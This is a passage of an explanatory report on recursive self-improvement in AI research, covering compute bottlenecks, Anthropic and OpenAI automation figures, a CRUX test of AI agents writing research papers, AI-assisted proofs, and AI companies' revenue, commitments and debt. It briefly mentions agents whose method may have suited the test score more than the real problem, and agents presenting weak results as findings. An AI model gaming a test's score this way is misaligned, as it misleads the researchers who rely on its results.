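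The 9% is probably too high as an average, since the people who reported the fourfold gain may have overestimated it. But early models helped researchers very little, so if the fourfold figure is close to right, recent models must have contributed more than 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

### Scarce chips and slow experiments

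AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing power for final training runs and the rest for experiments. The table shows what happens in the first example above, with λ at 0.9 and β at 0.6, if the stock of chips for experiments stays fixed.

| How research effort depends on chips for experiments | Growth rate after *A* doubles once | After *A* doubles ten times |
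|---|---|---|
| Not at all: *R* rises in proportion to *A* | 1.23 times the starting rate | 8 times |
| Equally with AI labour: *R* rises with the square root of *A* | 0.90 times | 0.35 times |
| Entirely: extra AI labour adds nothing | 0.66 times | 0.02 times |

The same returns to research produce an explosion in the first row and a slowdown in the second. Economists describe the difference by how easily one input can replace another. Scarce chips matter little if AI researchers can make up for running fewer experiments by thinking harder. But if every idea needs a test, a million extra AI researchers will just be waiting for chips.

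Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour and computing power can replace each other, and got opposite answers from two models. In the first, they replaced each other easily. In the second, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, they could hardly do so. If a company triples its chips but each useful experiment also needs three times as many, it can run no more experiments than before.

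Nobody outside the companies knows which model is closer to the truth. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, because small experiments can mislead, yet researchers can already use very small ones to predict some large-scale results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that new security rules restricted work on the company's Astra model in August 2026, and within a week the chips assigned to models of this kind in one type of training fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. Researchers evidently had other uses waiting for them, which suggests that chips were scarce.

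Training time also limits how much AI can speed up AI development. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Suppose a new generation needs nine months of research and then three months of training. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the next generation arrives after about four months instead of twelve, but even instant research would still leave three months of training. Companies can partly avoid this limit by improving the same model repeatedly with further training, or by finding ways to train with less computation.

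AI also helps more with some parts of the work than with others, which can make progress speed up only briefly. If two processes each use half of a company's computing power and AI cuts one's use to almost nothing, total use only halves. Some parts can also improve only so much. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as fast.

In practice the world's stock of chips is growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Better models attract money, which buys chips, which help to build better models. This second loop depends on the capital markets, since AI developers pay for much of their research with investors' money rather than revenue. A loss of confidence among investors could therefore slow the progress they were counting on.

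### Figures from inside Anthropic and OpenAI

*When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, June 2026) gives Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its own work. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion when Nolan (2026) covered the paper, so it had a reason to impress investors. Its support for an option to pause AI development is weak evidence of sincerity, because it expected to pause only if its main rivals verifiably did so too. But Favaro and Clark also published caveats that weaken several of their most impressive figures.

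By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This may be an underestimate, since some of the rest came from other automated tools. In the second quarter of 2026 a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines without regard to their quality.

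In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as they would with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Even so, the true gain is unlikely to have been near zero. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have assigned a person to it, so the example shows that AI makes new work worthwhile as well as speeding up old work.

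Anthropic's most impressive results come from tasks with a fixed goal. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and a real training run is unlikely to speed up by as much. The comparison between models is more reliable, because they all started from the same code.

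Another project looked more like real research. Anthropic had a team of Claude agents investigate whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score ran from 0%, for a strong model that did no better than its weak supervisor, to 100%, for one trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They devised every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, so the agents may have found a method that worked better on the test than on the underlying problem.

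Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It took 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026. Since Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, even mediocre suggestions should often have been better. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence of improvement, but the models were still far from matching a good researcher's judgement.

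OpenAI's figures from September 2026 are similar. Its research staff used 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for every day of human work. OpenAI announced that it had built a "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of the agents' work was high-level planning. OpenAI did not expect overall progress to speed up by as much as the individual figures.

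Some object that people still make the important decisions. Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If AI made everything but choosing a direction instant, research would become 20 times as fast when that choice is 5% of the work, but only four times as fast when it is 25%. Anthropic puts the share in single digits but gives no measurement. It also reports that people now struggle to review all the code Claude writes, so human time has become scarcer at a step that takes no great insight.

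### Two research questions and two rejections

Each of Anthropic's successful research tests gave the agents a score to raise. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, August 2026) tested agents without one. The study came from CRUX, a project that Narayanan and Kapoor help lead. It gave agents the central question of a paper that was not yet public, so they could not look up the answer. The graders were the people who wrote that paper, and they had spent months on the question. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. They preferred it to anonymous peer review partly because a company can submit many AI-written papers and mention only those that are accepted.

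The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was whether researchers can separate a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data becomes less accurate on new data, without raising alarms over harmless changes in the data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits and access to rented chips.

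The original researchers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The engineering was good: without human help on the research itself, the agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Both reviewers also found the agents' first ideas similar to their own. The agents then went wrong in five ways:

- They misjudged what a publishable paper requires. Both relied on small, hand-picked or artificial data, and then presented weak negative results as findings.
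- They could not think of a new approach when a test went badly. They answered criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.
- They didn't start again. The agent working on the alarm tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. It spent most of the remaining time arguing that no such alarm could exist, which its reviewer called a "huge leap".
- They used their resources badly. Both left more than half of their model credits unspent.
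- They lost track of instructions. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

The agents could also ask other AI systems to review their drafts. The agents' review tool never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at doing it. If so, developers could use AI reviewers to train better AI researchers, and open-ended research would become more like a verifiable task. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as accurate.

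A different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in different agent software, failed in many of the same ways on the alarm question. It did find a realistic dataset, but it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days and left very little of that for writing the paper.

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own solutions. Narayanan and the others who ran the study acknowledge that they already doubted RSI was imminent. These biases could explain a score of 3 instead of 4, but they hardly explain two papers this weak, one of which had no figures in its main text. A more serious weakness of the study is that no human researcher attempted the same questions in six days. The original teams worked for months, and a good graduate student might also have had little to show after a week.

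The main limitation of the study by Kirgis and colleagues is the age of the models it tested. They could not test the stronger Fable 5 because Anthropic had restricted what it could do in AI research, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since released better models. They planned further rounds with more papers and newer models, including Fable 5. Improvement could come quickly, since in trial runs extended reasoning alone made the same Opus model's papers noticeably better. Without it, the papers were too poor to send to the reviewers. Still, Chan and colleagues report that even GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

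An earlier CRUX test involved engineering rather than research. In Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it through Apple's review process with only one avoidable human intervention. The task was long and messy, but the agent always had a clear signal of whether it had succeeded. Before the research study, most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed underestimated the agents' engineering ability, expecting them to get stuck on technical errors. The collaborators gave a median chance of 30% that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

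### Famous proofs and creative insight

In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan argued that language models were "nowhere close" to the great eureka moments of science, in which someone connects ideas that had seemed unrelated. He allowed for exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. He suggested that people keep improving their mental picture of a problem while they work on it, or even while they sleep, which current AI can't do. He called this a hypothesis that needed testing.

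A severe test came within months, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, on 8 September. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. It proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, no practical method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with the help of AI, followed in November.

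The Navier–Stokes proof is the weaker evidence of machine insight, because people dispute where the idea came from. Live Science (September 2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reported the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster's view that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The Unique Games proof is stronger evidence. Scott Aaronson (October 2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. Narayanan had thought that insights of this kind, such as a new construction for a central conjecture, were far off, so his claim was too strong, at least for mathematics.

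The proofs don't contradict the CRUX failures, because a computer can check a proof. If each of 10,000 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the right construction, about ten will succeed, and a proof checker can identify them. If the agents write 10,000 papers about a language model's personality traits and ten are excellent, somebody has to read all 10,000 to find them.

AI research lies somewhere between the two. A company can test a faster version of existing code in minutes. To test a new design for a large model, it has to train one, since a small trial may not show how the design behaves at full size. RSI therefore depends less on whether AI can have original ideas than on how much time and computing power it takes to find out which ones work. This is why Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up work such as making models cheaper to run before it speeds up the search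 for new designs. If they are right, the proofs make rapid efficiency gains more likely but do little to relieve the shortage of chips for large experiments.

### Faster progress from smaller training runs

Models have been improving faster. The length of the software tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person, used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. Epoch AI (September 2026) found that the best score on its capabilities index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on the index on 9 November, five points above the previous record and ahead of that trend.

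Recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help build better AI systems, would speed up AI progress, but so would spending more on staff and chips. AI companies' staff doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025, and they also acquired many more chips. Faster progress would be evidence of a self-sustaining loop only if it happened while staff and chips stayed constant, and no leading company has tried holding them constant.

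Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and public estimates of the computation used had typically been too high. Outsiders had therefore attributed gains from better methods to larger training runs.

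Kaplan's account weakens one objection to recursive self-improvement (RSI), because it suggests that companies can make a lot of progress without ever-larger training runs. The objection is that automated research might achieve little until companies build much bigger data centres, since some researchers have found that new algorithms help large runs more than small ones. Companies would still need chips for experiments, and Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

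Kaplan's account also affects the 15% threshold, which Cunningham and colleagues based on efficiency tripling each year. An earlier outside estimate put the yearly gain at about sixfold. If efficiency grew sixfold while research effort tripled, the return to research would be about 1.6, and the threshold would fall to about 9% per point. This matches the rough estimate of what AI already contributes, so the loop might be close to sustaining itself.

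Research effort has probably grown more than threefold too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort also grew sixfold a year, the return would be back at 1 and the threshold back at 15%. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish this breakdown, among other figures.

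### Four separate achievements

Narayanan also argues that even successful RSI would not bring everything people expect of it. In the keynote, he distinguishes between RSI, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence, and says that none of them implies any of the others. He compares researchers to sailors heading for Hawaii, who can use one name for all the islands from far away but need to tell them apart when they are about to land.

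Recursive self-improvement (RSI) could mean very different things. At one extreme, a model might generate thousands of small changes to its own design, test them automatically and keep those that work. Narayanan calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", an automated version of the trial and error engineers already use to tune their systems. At the other extreme, AI would replace the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide. If a company truthfully announced that it had achieved RSI in the first sense, investors could think it meant the second.

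Cunningham and colleagues model this distinction mathematically, dividing abilities into narrow ones, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which produce economic value. Only the narrow abilities contribute to AI research, so progress could accelerate in programming and mathematics while AI got better at medicine or management no faster than before. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

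Several people who take recursive self-improvement (RSI) seriously agree with Narayanan that change outside AI research could still be slow. Anthropic writes that bottlenecks would still set the pace for most people, and Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much. The main disagreement is therefore about whether RSI would lead to humanlike AI.

The best reply to Narayanan is that one achievement can make another much more likely without implying it. Suppose human researchers have a 5% chance each year of working out how to make models learn on the job, an ability Dwarkesh Patel thinks models lack. The average wait would be 20 years, but if automated research raised the yearly chance to 30%, the wait would fall to just over three. RSI would still not imply humanlike AI, but a forecast that humanlike AI is decades away would probably be wrong.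 Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar route, in which a narrow system optimizing only its benchmark scores discovers a way for models to learn efficiently while in use.

Nobody knows whether automated research would raise the chance that much. If the discovery takes the kind of judgement that the CRUX agents lacked, the chance might hardly rise. But learning on the job may be easier to score than creativity, since a developer can give a model an unfamiliar task and a few corrections and measure how much it improves. AI could then search for a way to make models learn on the job much as it searched for the Unique Games proof, except that each serious attempt might need a large training run. The speed of the search would depend largely on how many such runs companies could afford.

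## What company accounts show about revenue, spending and debt

AI developers can keep doing large training runs only while customers, investors or lenders fund them. Outsiders can roughly estimate how much of this money comes from customers by using company accounts filed or leaked by early December 2026.

### One payment, several revenues

Each company in the chain from AI developer to chip maker records what it receives as revenue, so adding up their revenues counts the same dollar more than once. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). At that rate, if a law firm pays Anthropic $100, Anthropic pays a cloud provider $48. If the cloud provider spends $30 of that on chips, and the chip designer pays a factory $10 to make them, the four companies in the chain report $188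 of revenue in total, although the law firm paid only $100.

The same money can count as revenue for more than one AI company, as when a customer pays a model developer and the developer uses that money to pay a cloud provider. This is ordinary accounting, and it misleads people only when someone cites the sum of all AI revenues as evidence of demand.

The same dollar can also pass through one company twice. Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An Amazon cloud customer might buy Claude through Amazon's marketplace, and Anthropic might then spend some of that money on Amazon's computers.

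The timing of reported costs also makes the supply chain's profits look higher. If a cloud provider buys $10 billion of chips and spreads the cost over five years, the chip designer reports $10 billion of sales this year while the cloud provider reports only $2 billion of cost. Combined profits therefore look best while purchases are growing fast. They would shrink for several years after purchases levelled off, even if the companies lost no customers.

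### Anthropic's revenue and losses

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. Annual revenue had grown from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million the next year and $4.6 billion the year after that, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). The table covers the first three quarters of 2026. The adjusted margin leaves out shares given to staff and non-cash donations.

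| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | −13% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | 19% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | 15% |

Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic's two main reasons for the return to a loss. It had rented $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, at prices well above those in its long contracts, and recorded a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The adjusted figure also leaves out the cost of paying staff in shares, which is too generous because Anthropic would otherwise have to pay them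 more cash.

The net loss looks far worse, at $104 billion over the nine months on revenue of $33 billion. About nine tenths of it came from revaluing financial instruments, mostly convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If a company borrows $1 billion through notes that convert into shares worth $1 billion, and the shares then triple in value, it owes its lenders something worth $3 billion. It records a $2 billion loss, although it has paid out no cash. Anthropic's net loss was so large mainly because investors had come to value the company more highly. Its earlier shareholders do bear a cost, since they own a smaller part of the company once the notes convert, but the loss doesn't show whether the business's revenue covers its expenses.

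In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, and the company spent only $482 million on equipment. Equipment spending was low because Anthropic mostly rents chips that other companies bought. Its positive cash flow therefore can't show that those chips will earn back their cost.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still held $131 billion. In November, Anthropic and a few existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, and seven suppliers bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic received about $118 billion from the two sales before fees, which would leave it with roughly $250 billion. The share price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic (2026) in *Anthropic prices IPO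 at $83 per share*.

### How dependable Anthropic's customers are

Most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use. These fees made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions made up most of the rest. Many of these customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of revenue under contract but not yet earned, less than it took in over the next three months.

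By September 2026, customers who were already buying from Anthropic a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. More than 11,900 customers had paid over $100,000 in the previous twelve months, up from 950 a year before, and about 250 had paid over $10 million. So far, these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that firms try AI once and give up.

Some of Anthropic's revenue is less secure than the totals suggest. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of it, averaging some $1.7 billion each over nine months. Anthropic also estimates that 5 to 7% of this year's revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, and enforcing those rules means giving up that revenue. In the third quarter, lower prices on new models and negotiated discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped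 in the third quarter* (2026). That is small next to $17 billion, but a price war would be much harder to absorb because Anthropic's computing costs are largely fixed.

Anthropic reported a revenue run rate of $81 billion in November, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). A run rate projects recent sales over a whole year. Third-quarter revenue projected the same way gives $68 billion, so growth evidently continued into the autumn. But a run rate isn't money earned, and customers who pay by use could reduce it within weeks. Anthropic warned investors that its growth might slow sharply.

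### $895 billion of promises

By early November Anthropic had promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and data centres. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) breaks the total down:

- About $70 billion falls due in the twelve months to September 2027.
- About $448 billion falls due by the end of 2030, and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045.
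- About $214 billion belongs to arrangements that Anthropic can end, or that start only if certain conditions hold. That leaves about $682 billion, or 76%, with no such way out.
- Contracts without a fixed price could add another $150 to $175 billion, which the $895 billion leaves out.

Other published totals are lower because journalists counted fewer contracts or read earlier drafts. Tully, for example, counted seven deals in the October filing, worth a total of $630 billion. Anthropic could not cancel 70% of that amount.

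Some of Anthropic's contracts bind it much more firmly than others. It has promised Google's cloud business about $121 billion. If it buys less than the agreed amount, it must pay the difference, according to a draft of the prospectus quoted in *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026). A contract with SpaceX, which rents out the data centres it built for its own AI models, costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. But either side can end it on 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*.

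The $70 billion Anthropic owes for computing in the first year is less than its November revenue run rate of $81 billion, but payments then average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. Revenue would have to grow by more than two fifths from the November level just to cover computing, with nothing left for staff. To earn two dollars for every dollar spent on computing, as it did in the second quarter, Anthropic would need about $240 billion a year, three times as much as now.

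Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in its slowest recent quarter, so it may well manage that by 2028. But it has committed to costs years ahead, and its customers have made almost no commitments to it. If firms adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the first effect on Anthropic will be having to pay for computers it has no use for.

### What is known about OpenAI

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through a leak to the writer Ed Zitron, and the *Financial Times* verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion, with an operating loss of $20.9 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion. Close to half of its costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing and a major shareholder. Those payments exceeded OpenAI's revenue.

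Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites figures from the news site The Information that put OpenAI's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 at about $5.7 billion and its operating loss at 122% of revenue, or roughly $7 billion. This was somewhat better than in 2025, as OpenAI spent $2.22 for every dollar it earned, down from $2.60. Some of these costs are non-cash, such as shares for staff, so OpenAI used less of its investors' money than the losses suggest. These figures are also much older than Anthropic's. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters, and OpenAI's position may have changed a lot over the same months.

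### What the hyperscalers spend

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure (capex) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Capex is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly chips, data centres and power supply. Some reports put the four companies' total for 2026 at over $740 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up their latest plans and gets $720 to $740 billion, which is still nearly double the roughly $400 billion that four companies planned for 2025.

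Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capex. A company with negative free cash flow has to use savings, borrow or sell shares to pay for what it builds. The table combines Fitzgerald's figures for planned capex with third-quarter results that 樊 collected.

| Company | Planned capex, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter | Cloud revenue, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion | $46.0 billion, up 39% |
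| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion | $30.7 billion, up 103% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion | $33.2 billion, up 48% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion | Uses AI mainly to improve its advertising |

Together the four spent about $26 billion more than their operations brought in, though this is approximate because the companies don't all define capex the same way. The figure implies that operations paid for roughly seven eighths of that spending. Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, likewise found that the operations of the five biggest technology companies no longer covered their spending.

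Data centres account for only part of the shortfall. Alphabet also paid a $5.2 billion fine to the European Union and built up a stock of its own AI chips to sell. Amazon's position has changed the most. Its free cash flow was negative $42 billion over the twelve months to September, compared with positive $15 billion a year earlier.

The companies plan to spend more in 2027. Amazon expects a significant increase, and 樊 reports that the industry expects the group to spend about $1.3 trillion. The rating agency S&P expects six large builders, including Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. Negative cash flow is normal during construction, but it makes the builders depend on lenders and shareholders in a way they didn't two years ago.

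Borrowing has grown to match. EconoTimes reported an estimate of $599 billion for AI-related debt issued in 2026. More of the risk is in leases and guarantees, which the Federal Reserve put at over $3 trillion for seven firms. Cape Fear Advisors describe one arrangement in which a separate company borrows money, buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips, provides a guarantee. The borrowings of Google, Broadcom and Anthropic do not include this debt.

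Smaller builders have no other business to fall back on. Baker (2026) argues in *The Big Problem With AI* that Oracle and specialist firms such as CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, are especially exposed because they rely on debt.

### Backlogs and shortages

Companies building AI infrastructure defend their spending by saying that customers want more computing than the companies can supply, and there is good evidence for this. Microsoft spent less than planned in the third quarter only because other companies were late in delivering data centres. Anthropic paid well above its usual rate for $5 billion of computing rather than go without. Cloud companies are also selling at a healthy profit. Amazon's cloud business kept 39% of its revenue as operating profit, and Google's 36%.

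Customers' use of AI is growing faster than their spending on it. The 500 largest customers of Bedrock, the Amazon service that sells access to AI models, spent nearly seven times as much as a year earlier, while the amount of text the service processed grew almost 17-fold. The average price probably fell by more than half. Customers responded to the lower prices by buying much more AI. Builders of fibre networks hoped for the same response in 2000 but didn't get it in time. AI revenue has also grown faster than most forecasters expected.

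Amazon, Microsoft and Google took in about $110 billion from their cloud businesses in the third quarter, about $39 billion more than a year before. Quarterly capital spending at the four hyperscalers rose by about $96 billion over the same period. These sums aren't directly comparable, because a data centre earns revenue for years after it is built, and much cloud revenue has nothing to do with AI. But even if capital spending stopped growing, revenue would have to keep rising steeply for the spending to pay off.

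Cloud providers' backlogs are weaker evidence of demand than their size suggests. Microsoft has $677 billion of signed business that it has not yet delivered, 73% more than a year earlier. A provider's backlog includes promises from AI developers, whose ability to keep them depends on their own future sales. In the October filing, Anthropic owed Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026). Anthropic's own customers had signed for $10.8 billion. The backlogs would be much stronger evidence of demand if cloud providers published how much came from AI developers.

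### A circular deal, step by step

The shares that Anthropic sold to its suppliers in November are a well-documented case of circular financing. The money moves as follows:

1. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of the chip manufacturer TSMC paid Anthropic $26.0 billion for new shares. The shares carry no vote, but the price was the same $83 that the public paid.
2. Anthropic spends money on computing, including the $121 billion that it has promised Google's cloud business.
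3. Google and Microsoft record Anthropic's payments as cloud revenue and buy more equipment. Some of that money reaches Broadcom, Nvidia and AMD, which design chips, Micron, which makes memory, and TSMC, which manufactures the chips.
4. The suppliers report higher sales. If investors take those sales as a sign of strong demand for AI, the suppliers' Anthropic shares may rise too.

When suppliers invest in a company that buys from them, the amounts matter more than the fact that the money circulates. The suppliers' $26 billion was 22% of what Anthropic and its shareholders raised in November, and it would cover about 37% of Anthropic's computing bill for the next year. Anthropic's customers were paying about three times $26 billion a year. Anthropic could therefore have met the next year's computing bill without the suppliers' investment, and very little of its revenue growth can have come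 from the suppliers. Supplier money would matter a lot more to a developer whose customers cover less than half its costs, as OpenAI's did early in 2026.

The suppliers paid the same price as other investors, which is some reassurance that they were not simply buying orders. But a dollar of Anthropic shares costs a supplier less than it costs a pension fund. Suppose a chip designer buys $5 billion of a developer's shares, and the developer spends all of it on the designer's chips, which cost $2 billion to make. The designer reports $3 billion of profit and, if it could not have sold those chips to anyone else, has given up only $2 billion of cash for shares priced at $5 billion. Suppliers therefore have a reason to buy at prices that other investors would refuse. That reason mostly disappears in a shortage, because another customer would have paid cash for the chips, so circular deals ought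 to worry investors most when chips are easy to get.

Anthropic has also promised money to companies it invests in, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). Anthropic describes the value of these investments as not material.

### How much computing paying users support

One way to divide the demand for computing between customers and investors is by the share of each developer's costs that its customers covered. This treats computing like any other cost and assumes that investors paid the rest.

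| Developer and period | Revenue | Operating costs | Share that customers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34.0 billion | 38% |
| OpenAI, first quarter of 2026 | $5.7 billion | $12.7 billion | 45% |
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $6.4 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | 97% |

In the first quarter of 2026, revenue from customers covered about 55% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined costs. The true share was somewhat higher because some of those costs were non-cash, and it has almost certainly risen since, given Anthropic's results. If OpenAI was still losing $7 billion a quarter by the autumn, the two companies' combined losses were about $7.5 billion. Even if all of that money had gone to the three big cloud businesses, it would equal 7% of their revenue and about a fifth of their revenue growth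 over the year.

This rough estimate could be too low. It leaves out other AI developers, some of which have much less revenue. It also treats all customer payments as separate from investors' money, though some of Anthropic's customers are presumably start-ups that pay with venture capital. Still, the common claim that investors fund most of AI developers' demand for computing was about right for OpenAI in 2025 but is wrong for Anthropic in 2026.

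The answer changes if one asks what the computers are doing. Kahn reports that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, while EconoTimes puts its total bill for computing and infrastructure at $8.9 billion. If both figures are right, customers used about a quarter of the computing and paid for all of it. Most of the rest went on research, training and Anthropic's own use of Claude. (Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone. That is more than the total, so it probably includes other research costs.)

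Customers' payments therefore fund much of the research, but Anthropic could cut it sharply without turning away any users. The company continues it because it expects better models to earn more, or fears that rivals will build them first. This part of the demand depends on expectations even when investors aren't funding it.

### Which spending would stop without new funding

If investors and lenders stopped providing money tomorrow, specialist data-centre firms would probably stop building first, since they pay for construction with debt. OpenAI would have to cut its research once its reserves ran low. Anthropic could carry on for years, though signing more contracts on the same scale would be reckless.

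The large hyperscalers could pay for most of what they build today with cash from their operations, but not for what they plan to build next. At the third-quarter rate, their operations generate about $740 billion in cash a year. Even if that grew by a fifth, they would need more than $400 billion in new funding to spend $1.3 trillion in 2027.

A company can depend on investors' money without depending on hype. Anthropic's prospectus contains some grand language, such as the promise of an "age of miracles", but also about 94 pages of risks. The company told investors that it did not expect growth to continue at the same pace, and warned that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all". Anthropic estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and investors then paid $83. They may have paid too much, but they can't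 easily say that Anthropic hid the risks.

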